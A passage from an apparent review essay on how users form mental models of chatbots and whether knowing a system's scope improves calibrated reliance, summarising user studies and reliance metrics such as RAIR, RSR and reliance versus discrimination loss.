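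People seem to prefer early guidance with text chatbots too. In *Exploring Users' Preferences for Chatbot's Guidance Type and Timing*, Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2021) asked 24 people who had used a chatbot to book films and travel to rank nine guidance options. Examples shown at the start of a task ranked highest, averaging 6.6 out of 9. Guidance after a failure scored 4.0 to 4.3, better only than no guidance (2.5), and many participants disliked having to fail before they got help.

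Some participants liked examples because they could copy one and change the date. Copying makes the current task easier, but it may not help with a request unlike any of the examples. A customer who has copied "What is the fee on my gold card?" knows that one question works, but to predict whether the chatbot will compare two cards, they would need a rule such as "it can look up any card's published terms".

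### Changing the chatbot to fit its users

Companies can also design the chatbot to meet users' expectations instead of trying to change them. Vanderlyn and colleagues' test of travel-reimbursement chatbots is good evidence for this approach, because the 63 participants expected incompatible things. Some planned to write as they would to a person, and others planned to type keywords. Some expected a detailed answer and others a short one. No fixed design could have matched them all.

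One chatbot gave a single answer to each question, and another led every user through a series of questions. A third, adaptive chatbot used the first message to determine whether the person wanted a direct answer or more guidance. People found the correct answer in 81% of conversations with the adaptive chatbot, compared with 57% for the single-answer one and 46% for the one that always asked questions. Trust and usability ratings were also highest for the adaptive chatbot, but not significantly.

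The adaptive chatbot's higher success rate may be due at least partly to better language understanding rather than adaptation. It used GPT-4o-mini to interpret what people wrote, while the other two used a simpler program to compare messages with stored text. After people used the chatbot that always asked questions, their average agreement that it could understand natural language fell by 1.15 points on a five-point scale. A fairer comparison would give all three chatbots the same language model.

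The study also measured how expectations changed after three conversations. People who used the single-answer chatbot largely stopped expecting it to help them clarify a vague question, and their agreement that it would do so fell by 2.19 points. They learned this limit without anyone explaining it, probably because they ran into it every time they asked something vague. Users of the adaptive chatbot did not change their expectations significantly. This is consistent with the chatbot behaving as they had assumed, but it doesn't mean that they could have described its limits.

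Adapting to users in this way works for conversational style but not for missing tools. If half of a bank's customers expect the chatbot to send reminders, the bank has to either add a scheduler or tell them that the chatbot can't send reminders.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

The clearest benefit from explaining scope comes from a study of charts, where scope meant what people could learn from each chart rather than what a chatbot could do. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed people an AI system's predictions about whether a bank would raise an applicant's credit limit. Each prediction came with a chart that explained one aspect of it. Some participants saw a feature-importance chart, which shows how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. Others saw a curve of how the score would change if one fact, such as the applicant's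 debt, were different.

Each chart leaves some questions unanswered. The curve shows what would happen if the applicant had less debt, but not whether debt mattered more than income in the actual decision. In interviews, people often missed such limits and made up plausible assumptions to reach an answer.

In the main experiment, 316 people studied charts for two applicants. One group had only the chart and a short note on what it shows. A second group questioned a chatbot that told them when the chart couldn't answer a question and explained why. A third group's chatbot also supplied a different chart that could answer it. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct response to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

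| What people had | Unanswerable questions recognised, feature importance | Unanswerable questions recognised, curve |
|--|--|--|
| Chart and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the feature-importance chart, explaining the limits also raised accuracy on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 79.2%, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Some of the paper's overall accuracy figures don't match its figures for the two kinds of question, but the discrepancies are about 5 percentage points, much smaller than the gains in the table.

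The participants in the first row had read what the chart showed, but most still failed to work out what it didn't show. A company that relies on a short description of its chatbot may have the same problem, because a customer who reads "I can answer questions about cards and loans" may not conclude that the chatbot can't set a reminder.

Part of the benefit may have come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others spent 10. But there are also good reasons why explaining the scope worked better here than in the recipe study. The explanations answered questions that people had just asked, and the test covered the same kinds of limits. The comparison group also had no way to learn from experience. A recipe agent that can't filter by season will sometimes visibly fail to do it, but people who read too much into a chart get no such sign of their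 mistake. A chatbot that invents summaries of web pages also gives users little sign that it has failed, so explaining its limits might help more than it did with the recipe agent.

Offering an alternative could also help users of a bank's chatbot. If it replies "I can't send reminders, but you can set one under Payments", the customer can still get a reminder and may find the limit easier to remember. Among people with the feature-importance chart, those told only about its limits were less satisfied with its level of detail than those told nothing about them. Supplying a second chart removed this drop. A company might therefore be reluctant to explain a limit if it has no alternative to offer.

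### Predicting what the chatbot will answer

People might find a chatbot's explanations of earlier answers more useful for predicting its next answers than a list of its capabilities. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations improve simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answers. In the first phase, the 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how it would answer a related question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They were told to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

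Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Random guessing would give 50%. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The benefit varied with how the second question differed from the first. When it added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it changed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing. For three sets of questions written by language models, accuracy barely changed or fell slightly. With 100 predictions of each kind, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

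Participants' notes help explain the mixed results. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One person read that programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation, that a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", didn't help because the new question had changed the conditions. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

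Hong and Roth also had language models make the same kind of predictions, and explanations helped the models much more than they helped people. Averaged over the kinds of question, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time. A company that tested its explanations on language models could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help its customers.

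### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

A person who writes a chatbot's instructions knows them better than a customer would. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, the participants predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and humour. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the language model's internal activity as it processed the instructions.

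People had a reasonable idea of what their instructions would do, but not of how strong the effect would be. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). But their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot had usually written instructions that scored higher for empathy.

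Even the errors about strength are uncertain. Participants rated traits from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to match scores on a different scale, which they say may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. Some of the 11 errors also overlap, because honesty and sycophancy were opposite ends of one rating. The scores are themselves predictions of behaviour, and they matched the trait level requested in test instructions closely for empathy but only weakly for the tendency to make things up.

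About half of the participants then saw a diagram of their chatbot's scores. They rated it as very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and afterwards reported more trust in the chatbot than the other group (5.60 against 5.13), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Everyone had predicted the chatbot's traits before the diagram appeared, so the study can't show whether it improved those predictions. The effect on trust is also doubtful, because the change in trust over the study did not differ significantly between the groups.

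### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

An explanation can make someone more confident in every prediction, but it improves accuracy only when it changes a wrong prediction to a right one. Suppose a person makes 100 predictions and gets 61 right. After reading the explanations, they correct five mistakes and introduce three new ones. They now have 63 right, and 92 of their predictions haven't changed. If the explanations seemed to support those 92, the person could become much more confident in all of them, including the 34 that are still wrong.

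Higher confidence would be useful if the increase were mainly in correct predictions, because people could then rely on the predictions they felt sure of and check the rest. An average confidence rating can't show whether this happened in Hong and Roth's study. The phase with explanations also always came last, so confidence may have risen partly because people were seeing the questions a second time. A group that answered twice without explanations would have shown how much confidence rises with familiarity alone.

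The content of an explanation can also mislead people about how much they have learned. GPT-4's explanations justified an answer that participants had already seen, which made that answer seem more sensible, but participants had to predict a different one. A customer using the bank's app might read a clear explanation of why the chatbot quoted a certain annual fee and feel that they understand how it handles fees. The explanation may not mention whether the chatbot looked the fee up, which the customer would need to know to judge its next answer.

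People may also like having an explanation even if they learn nothing from it. Participants in Karny and colleagues' study wanted to see the diagram again, though it had no measurable effect on how they designed their chatbots. Participants in Degachi and colleagues' study liked the links under a chatbot's replies, but most did not infer from them that the chatbot had searched the web. Companies that judge an explanation by customer satisfaction could easily keep one that teaches customers nothing.

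### Which predictions scope information improves

Information about scope is most likely to help people predict whether a chatbot can handle a request at all. Xuan and colleagues' participants became much better at a similar judgement about charts, and the early warning from the robot waiter seems to have helped people recognise one of its weaknesses. The recipe study, the most direct test with a conversational agent, found no such benefit, though it could have missed a moderate one.

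The argument that telling users a chatbot's scope helps them predict when it will succeed relies more on logic than on experiments. A chatbot without a scheduler can't deliver reminders, but a customer who knows this still has to think of it when the chatbot promises one. Telling the language model about the missing scheduler, as Tang and colleagues did, makes such promises rarer but doesn't help the customer recognise a false one if the model still makes it. None of these experiments tested whether people could predict which new questions a chatbot would get right after being told how competent it was at different tasks, for instance that it was good with fees and weak on interest.

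Users' predictions of what a reply will contain are the least likely to improve when users are told a chatbot's scope. Even explanations of individual answers, which are more specific than any description of scope, improved people's predictions by only two percentage points.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read either a description of a chatbot's scope or an equally long text about something else. Everyone would then predict whether the chatbot would attempt each of a set of new requests, whether it would succeed and roughly what it would reply. The researchers would run the requests through the same deployment and compare the results with the predictions. The description should leave out some of the requests, since people can answer the others from memory. Half of each group should use the chatbot for a week before making their predictions, because the description adds little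 if people would soon learn the same thing on their own.

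## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

A customer who suspects that the bank's chatbot has got a question wrong still has to decide what to do with its answer. The last premise of the argument is that predicting a system better improves such decisions about relying on it. Testing this premise requires counting how often people follow a system when they should and reject it when they should.

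### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from John Lee and Katrina See. By their definition, people trust an automated system if they expect it to further their goals even though they can't be sure of the outcome and could be worse off if it fails. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by observing whether people act on a system's advice.

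People can rely on a system without trusting it. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI system's advice. A survey showing that customers trust a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how much they rely on its answers.

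"Compliance" has a narrower meaning in research on alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes it from reliance. People comply when they act on an alarm, and rely when they take no precautions because the alarm is silent. A bank customer complies with a fraud alert by blocking the card, and relies on the alerts by not reading the monthly statement when no alert has arrived. False alarms are a reason to comply less, and missed frauds are a reason to rely less.

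Most studies of AI advice use "reliance" to mean following the advice, because the systems they test always recommend an answer. Meyer's distinction still matters for chatbots. The simulated shopper, for example, relied on the agent's silence about the shop's rule and cancelled a whole order.

### Four cases of disagreement

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer a question alone, see the system's answer, and then answer again. If the first two answers differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes:

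| User's first answer | System's answer | User's final answer | Outcome |
|--|--|--|--|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out questions on which the user and the chatbot agree from the start. If a customer already thinks a fee is €40 and the chatbot also says €40, nobody can tell whose judgement the customer relied on. An older approach, which fits the definition from *Beyond Accuracy*, includes these questions and counts the customer as over-relying if both were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer and colleagues'. Two studies with different rates of over-reliance may therefore have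 counted different things.

Asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists this technique among three that earlier researchers used to reduce over-reliance. People who have committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, but a customer who asks a chatbot about a fee usually has no answer in mind. Over-reliance could therefore be more common in ordinary use than in these experiments.

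### The measures, with 40 disagreements

The simplest measure is the switch fraction, which shows how often people change their answer to the system's:

switch fraction = switches to the system's answer / all disagreements

It doesn't take into account who was right. Schemmer and colleagues use a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches / cases where the system was right and the user at first wrong

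relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals to switch / cases where the user was right and the system wrong

Suppose a customer answers a long series of yes-or-no questions about bank charges and disagrees with the chatbot on 40 of them:

| | Switched | Kept own answer | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
| Chatbot right, customer at first wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Customer right, chatbot wrong | 6 | 9 | 15 |
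| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The switch fraction is 26/40, or 65%. RAIR is 20/25, or 0.80, so the customer under-relied in 20% of the cases where the chatbot was right. RSR is 9/15, or 0.60, so the customer over-relied in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. In total, 29 of the 40 final answers are correct.

Both measures are necessary because a person can raise either one by switching more or less often. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Someone who switches at random in 65% of cases has a RAIR of about 0.65 and an RSR of about 0.35, which add up to 1. The customer's scores add up to 1.40, so the switches were better than random.

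Two people can be equally accurate but rely on the chatbot differently. If another customer makes 23 of the 25 correct switches but only 6 of the 15 correct refusals, 29 final answers are again correct, but RAIR is 0.92 and RSR is 0.40. This customer follows the chatbot more readily than the first and is slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Real interventions can produce the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. An overall score can also improve when people follow all advice more often, if the advice is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between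 right and wrong advice.

Measures of over-reliance can give different results when questions have more than two options. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) defines over-reliance as the share of disagreements with a wrong system in which the user switches to its answer. With two options, this equals 1 − RSR. But the doctors in the study chose between four diagnoses, so a doctor and the system could disagree and both be wrong. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another counts as over-reliance by this definition, but does not affect RSR.

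### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone gets 60% right. All 20 of the chatbot's errors are among 25 questions about recent events. A user who knows only the two averages should always follow the chatbot, and will get 80 answers right.

A user who also knows where the errors are can do better by following the chatbot on every question except the 25 about recent events. The chatbot's answers to the other 75 are all right. The user answers those 25 without the chatbot and gets 60% of them right, which adds 15 for a total of 90. This rule would help even a user who knew much less about the news, because the chatbot gets only five of the 25 right.

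The rule works because the errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If the 20 errors had been random, the user could not have avoided them and should have followed the better performer every time. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that people who decide whom to follow only from average past performance can never do better than the system or the person would alone. They use the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snow, where experienced photographers override it.

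Someone who knows that the chatbot can't search the web could work out the rule about recent events without seeing any accuracy figures. In this example, following that rule would give them ten more correct answers.

### Following at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

Users can lose correct answers by following a system too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two kinds of loss. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compare four scores:

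- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the system and never following it.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers and makes the best use of the available information.
- *R*ₘ is the best expected score for someone who follows the system as often as the real person does, but in the most suitable cases.
- *B* is the real person's score.

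The two losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Dividing by *R* − *R*₀ expresses each loss as a share of what an ideal decision-maker could gain by combining the two sources of answers.

In the example of 100 questions, *R*₀ is 80. If the topic is the only clue to whether the chatbot is right, *R* is 90. Suppose also that each question has two options and the user's 60% accuracy is the same whether the chatbot is right or wrong. They will then disagree on 30 of the 75 ordinary questions, where the chatbot is always right. They will also disagree on 14 of the 25 about recent events, where the chatbot is right twice and the user 12 times. Four users with the same knowledge of the subjects could use the chatbot like this:

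| How the user decides | Disagreements in which the user follows | Correct answers (*B*) | Best possible at that rate (*R*ₘ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Always follows | 44 of 44 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows half the time on each topic | 22 of 44 | 70 | 82 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Follows on 23 ordinary and 7 recent questions | 30 of 44 | 78 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Follows except on recent events | 30 of 44 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

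The user who follows the chatbot on 23 ordinary and seven recent questions relies on it at exactly the right rate, but gets 12 fewer answers right than the user who knows the rule. Advice to trust the chatbot more or less would not help, but knowing its scope would help the user tell which questions to treat differently. Scope knowledge should therefore mainly reduce discrimination loss.

The user who always follows the chatbot is an exception. This user doesn't distinguish between topics, yet has no discrimination loss, because someone who follows every answer never chooses which ones to follow. Learning how the chatbot performs on recent events would raise this user's score by ten, and all of that gain would appear as lower reliance loss. A study of scope knowledge should therefore report both losses, especially if many participants begin by accepting everything.

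Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using the participants' answers. An experiment like that can show almost no benefit from knowing the AI's scope.

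The benchmark can be difficult to estimate. If every question in an experiment is unique, a researcher who assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the observed results is in effect giving it the answers. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 90 to 92, since the ideal decision-maker would also follow the chatbot in the two disagreements about recent events where the chatbot was right. No real user could identify those two cases from the topic alone. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar questions.

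### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even the user who follows the best available rule gets an imperfect score on outcome-based measures. This user rejects the chatbot's two correct answers about recent events, which counts as under-reliance and makes their RAIR 30/32, or 0.94. But at the time, those two answers looked no different from the 12 wrong ones.

Fok and Weld call this kind of scoring outcome-graded. They prefer strategy-graded scoring, which counts following the system as appropriate if the system is expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the system the one time it is wrong, outcome-graded scoring counts this as a mistake, though almost anyone would call the decision sensible.

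Researchers should therefore judge calibrated reliance by which decision was better in expectation, given what the person could know. They can't tell this from a single result, so they have to estimate how likely the system and the person were to be right in similar cases, as Guo and colleagues' benchmark does.

Experiments can make sensible reliance look worse than it is by including unusually many system errors. Schemmer and colleagues' system could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones with 86% accuracy, but they chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it got eight wrong. This gave them enough errors to measure RSR. However, a participant who knew the 86% figure and reasonably followed the system every time would have got the same eight reviews wrong and had an RSR of 0.

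### When checking costs more than the error

Chatbot users can often check an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of a check that would reveal and correct the error, checking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

If a chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong about a branch's opening hours, and a wasted trip would take 20 minutes, the expected loss is one minute. A customer who would need two minutes to check should accept the answer, even though it will occasionally mean a wasted trip. An outcome-based measure would count each of those trips as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh effort this way, and over-rely less when a correct answer matters much more to them, as with an email to their boss.

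Knowing a chatbot's scope helps users decide which answers to check. If each error in the 100-question example wastes ten minutes and each check takes three, a user who knows only that 20% of answers are wrong expects to lose two minutes per unchecked answer. Checking takes longer than that, so the user checks nothing and loses 200 minutes to the 20 errors. A user who knows that the errors are all in answers about recent events expects to lose eight minutes per unchecked answer on that topic and none elsewhere. Checking those 25 answers takes 75 minutes and removes every error.

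A system can also make its answers easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI system that reports that a maze has a route to the exit. If it also draws the route, a person can confirm the answer by following the line. Similarly, a bank customer could check a card's fee by opening a link to the source page, if that page contains the figure.

### Answers that are partly right

All these measures are easiest to apply when an answer is either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly studied reliance on classification systems and done little work on measures for generated text. Guo and colleagues assume in their framework that a person chooses either their own answer or the system's, but a chatbot user can keep one sentence and rewrite the next.

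For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a customer expects to pay €200 in interest, reads €300 in the chatbot's reply and settles on €250, the weight is 50/100, or 0.5. This measures how much the customer relied on the chatbot, but not whether moving further would have been better.

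For longer answers, a researcher could score each claim separately. Suppose the chatbot correctly states a card's annual fee and payment date but gets the charge for foreign payments wrong. A customer who accepts the first two claims and checks the third has relied on the reply well, but a single score for the whole reply could not show this. However, some claims matter more than others, and a customer who accepts three correct claims may still be misled because the chatbot left out a fourth. Advice about personal or moral choices is even harder to score because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, it may have no single correct answer.

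The measures also miss people who never ask the chatbot for help with something it can do, because they receive no advice to reject. Researchers could detect this kind of under-reliance by giving people a set of tasks and letting them choose which to bring to the chatbot.

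## Whether accurate mental models lead to better calibrated reliance

A full test of whether knowing a system better improves reliance would vary what people are taught about it, check that they learned it, and compare how often they follow its correct and incorrect advice. Most studies do only part of this.

### A game about one system's errors

Bansal and colleagues, who defined the error boundary, also used a game to test whether people can learn one. Workers hired online saw objects pass along an assembly line and had to say whether each was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, which the worker could accept, or the worker could press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

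If Marvin has a chance *p* of being right about an object, accepting its answer earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so the workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning where Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker then learned to reject the advice on blue ones too, made a mistake on another red one, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. Workers in general also moved closer to the best possible decisions as they played.

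Workers scored higher when the boundary was simple, with Marvin failing on one combination of features, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider.

Consistent errors were also easier to learn. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the faulty group, but never outside it, workers still improved. When it failed on 85% of that group and also on 15% of all other objects, only about half of the workers chose the best action, and they hardly improved with practice.

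The payoffs may explain part of this last result. Outside the faulty group, accepting Marvin's advice was now worth only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. A worker who pressed "compute" every time therefore gave up little and had little reason to learn the boundary.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a company may do better with a slightly less accurate system if people can learn its errors more easily. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so few other studies can confirm this. The experiment was also small, with 25 workers in each condition. The researchers removed workers with scores in the bottom quarter to exclude people who hadn't made an effort, but this may also have removed people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. The paper describes random assignment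 only between matched versions of a boundary, such as red squares and blue circles, so some differences between conditions could come from differences between the workers.

The game has no separate test of knowledge either, so a worker who knew about the small circles but ignored the rule would look the same as one who had never noticed it. The results show that people can learn which errors a system makes and use that knowledge in the same task, but not how often they fail to use it.

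### Learning when to pay for a better translation

Han and colleagues used a more realistic task, in which the system's errors followed no simple rule. Their 45 participants each worked through 16 passages that they could hear in French and read in an English machine translation. Participants could have a professional retranslate any sentence before a separate program used the English text to answer a multiple-choice question.

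A correct answer from the program earned 12 points, reduced in proportion to the number of sentences retranslated. Retranslating one sentence out of four left nine points, for example, and retranslating all four left none. If the program answered wrongly because the participant had missed a serious error, the participant lost six points.

Eleven of the 16 passages contained translation errors that made the program fail. Someone who trusted every sentence would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6, and someone who had everything retranslated would have scored 0. Participants averaged 45, so they could tell some of the bad sentences from the good ones. But if every passage had four sentences and at most one was faulty, a person who always found the faulty one would have scored 5 × 12 + 11 × 9 = 159.

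Participants who spoke fluent or intermediate French scored better as the session went on, while those with only basic French did not improve and tended to request more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Han and colleagues conclude that people refine their mental models with practice, especially if they know some of the source language.

That is plausible, but participants may also have improved because they learned how the scoring worked. The link with fluency results partly from the method, because the researchers moved some people between the fluency groups according to how well they rated translation quality. The "fluent" group therefore included people who had already shown that they could judge translations well.

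### People who understood more and did better

Two other studies measured people's mental models separately from their results. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had 89 people play a word game with WordBot, an AI system that gave one-word hints. The player had up to five guesses at the target word. The hints could be poor. For "Paris", WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant".

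Afterwards, players answered a survey about what they thought WordBot could do. Those who had won less often than the median agreed more strongly that it adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses (4.6 against 3.9) and remembered earlier games (4.4 against 3.6). In fact, it rarely adjusted its hints and had no memory of earlier games.

These beliefs could easily lead to losses. A player who thinks WordBot is responding to the last guess will look for a connection between that guess and the next hint, and will usually be misled. But the link between beliefs and losing is a correlation, and players took the survey after the games, so winning may have shaped their beliefs rather than the other way round. Players who are good at word association might also win more and notice more about the hints. Familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning did not predict winning, which makes some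 explanations based on ability less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The differences are also uncertain because Gero and colleagues compared answers to seven questions, and the three significant results had *p*-values of 0.01 or 0.02. Playing ten games instead of five made no significant difference to any answer, so practice alone did not make the mental models more accurate.

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people access to an internet radio service that recommended songs. Users could correct it, for instance by telling it that a song was too mellow. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on using the service. A randomly chosen half also spent 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it determined which artists were similar.

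The researchers then asked six questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles. They scored each answer from −24 to 24, based on whether it was right and how many other options the person could eliminate. The group with the extra training scored higher both immediately and five days later. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a short explanation can improve people's understanding of a system.

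The evidence linking understanding to results is weaker. Participants whose mental models improved most over the five days were significantly more likely to get the service working to their satisfaction. But Kulesza and colleagues did not assign people to improve. Someone who cared more about music might have spent longer adjusting the recommendations, and so both learned more and got better songs. The participants who improved most also may not have had the most accurate models, since someone whose score rose from −6 to 6 improved more than someone who stayed at 18.

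Neither study measured calibrated reliance directly. WordBot's players had no other source of hints, and a song recommendation has no right answer apart from what the listener likes.

### From knowledge to a decision

In the assembly-line game, workers who knew where Marvin failed could hardly avoid using that knowledge. They could see the relevant features of each object, had no judgement of their own to weigh against Marvin's, could get the right answer with one free click, and lost money immediately when they made a mistake.

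A bank customer has few of these advantages. To benefit from knowing that the chatbot is weak on interest, the customer must recognise when a question depends on it. They must also know whether they could do better themselves and, if not, have a practical way to check the answer. Finally, they must act on what they know instead of accepting the figure because it looks plausible.

### Recognising the case at hand

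People learn some signs of error more easily than others. Participants in Han and colleagues' study quickly learned to respond to incomplete or unnatural translations. They did worst on errors related to the topic. The translator was weaker on sport than on science, but participants improved little on these errors, even though they knew that every passage would be about one or the other. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to identify a passage's topic unless someone pointed it out.

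This is a problem for a bank that tells customers its chatbot is "good with fees, weak on interest". Customers would probably notice a garbled sentence, but they might not realise that the warning applies to a question about the cost of paying a bill late, which may involve both a fee and interest.

Contradictions are easier to see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions. Each question came with a response from Theta, the fictitious language model that Chen and colleagues later used in their follow-up to the video experiment. Theta was right half of the time, but participants were not told this. One response said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would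 make Brazil's share about half.

When Theta's answer was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions appeared only in wrong responses, so people who took them as a warning made better decisions, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Even with this cue, most people accepted the wrong answer. The drop in agreement may also have another cause. The contradictions occurred in responses to only three of the 12 questions, and Kim and colleagues did not create them deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

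People also judge answers by how confident they sound, and how confident a phrase sounds depends on what they have heard before. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to play a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw only the opening of each agent's answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They could rely on the answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look it up later for no points.

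Both agents made 20 moderately confident statements. One agent's other ten statements were highly confident, and the other agent's were uncertain. Players relied on the moderate statements 52.4% of the time when they came from the usually confident agent, and 57.4% of the time when they came from the usually uncertain one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, which is the same gap.)

The average effect is less certain than the paper suggests, because its statistical test seems to count resampled data as new observations. Fifty people judged 20 moderate statements from each agent, making about 1,000 decisions per agent. If these decisions were independent, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points.

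If the effect is real, it could be either sensible or harmful. When a system that usually expresses certainty gives a "pretty sure", that answer may be less reliable than its others. A customer who has learned how the bank's chatbot normally words its replies could then treat the change as a warning, but only if the chatbot's wording reflects its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured whether people relied on the statements but did not measure whether that reliance was justified.

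Another of their experiments suggests that people bring ideas from older technology to this judgement. Players relied on moderately confident statements about 59% of the time when questions covered college mathematics and algebra, but 50% of the time when they covered law. The researchers suspect this is because people think of computers as good at calculation. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues more broadly that mental models carried over from predictable machines and from human teamwork don't fit systems that do some tasks extremely well and fail unexpectedly at others.

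### Knowing one's own ability

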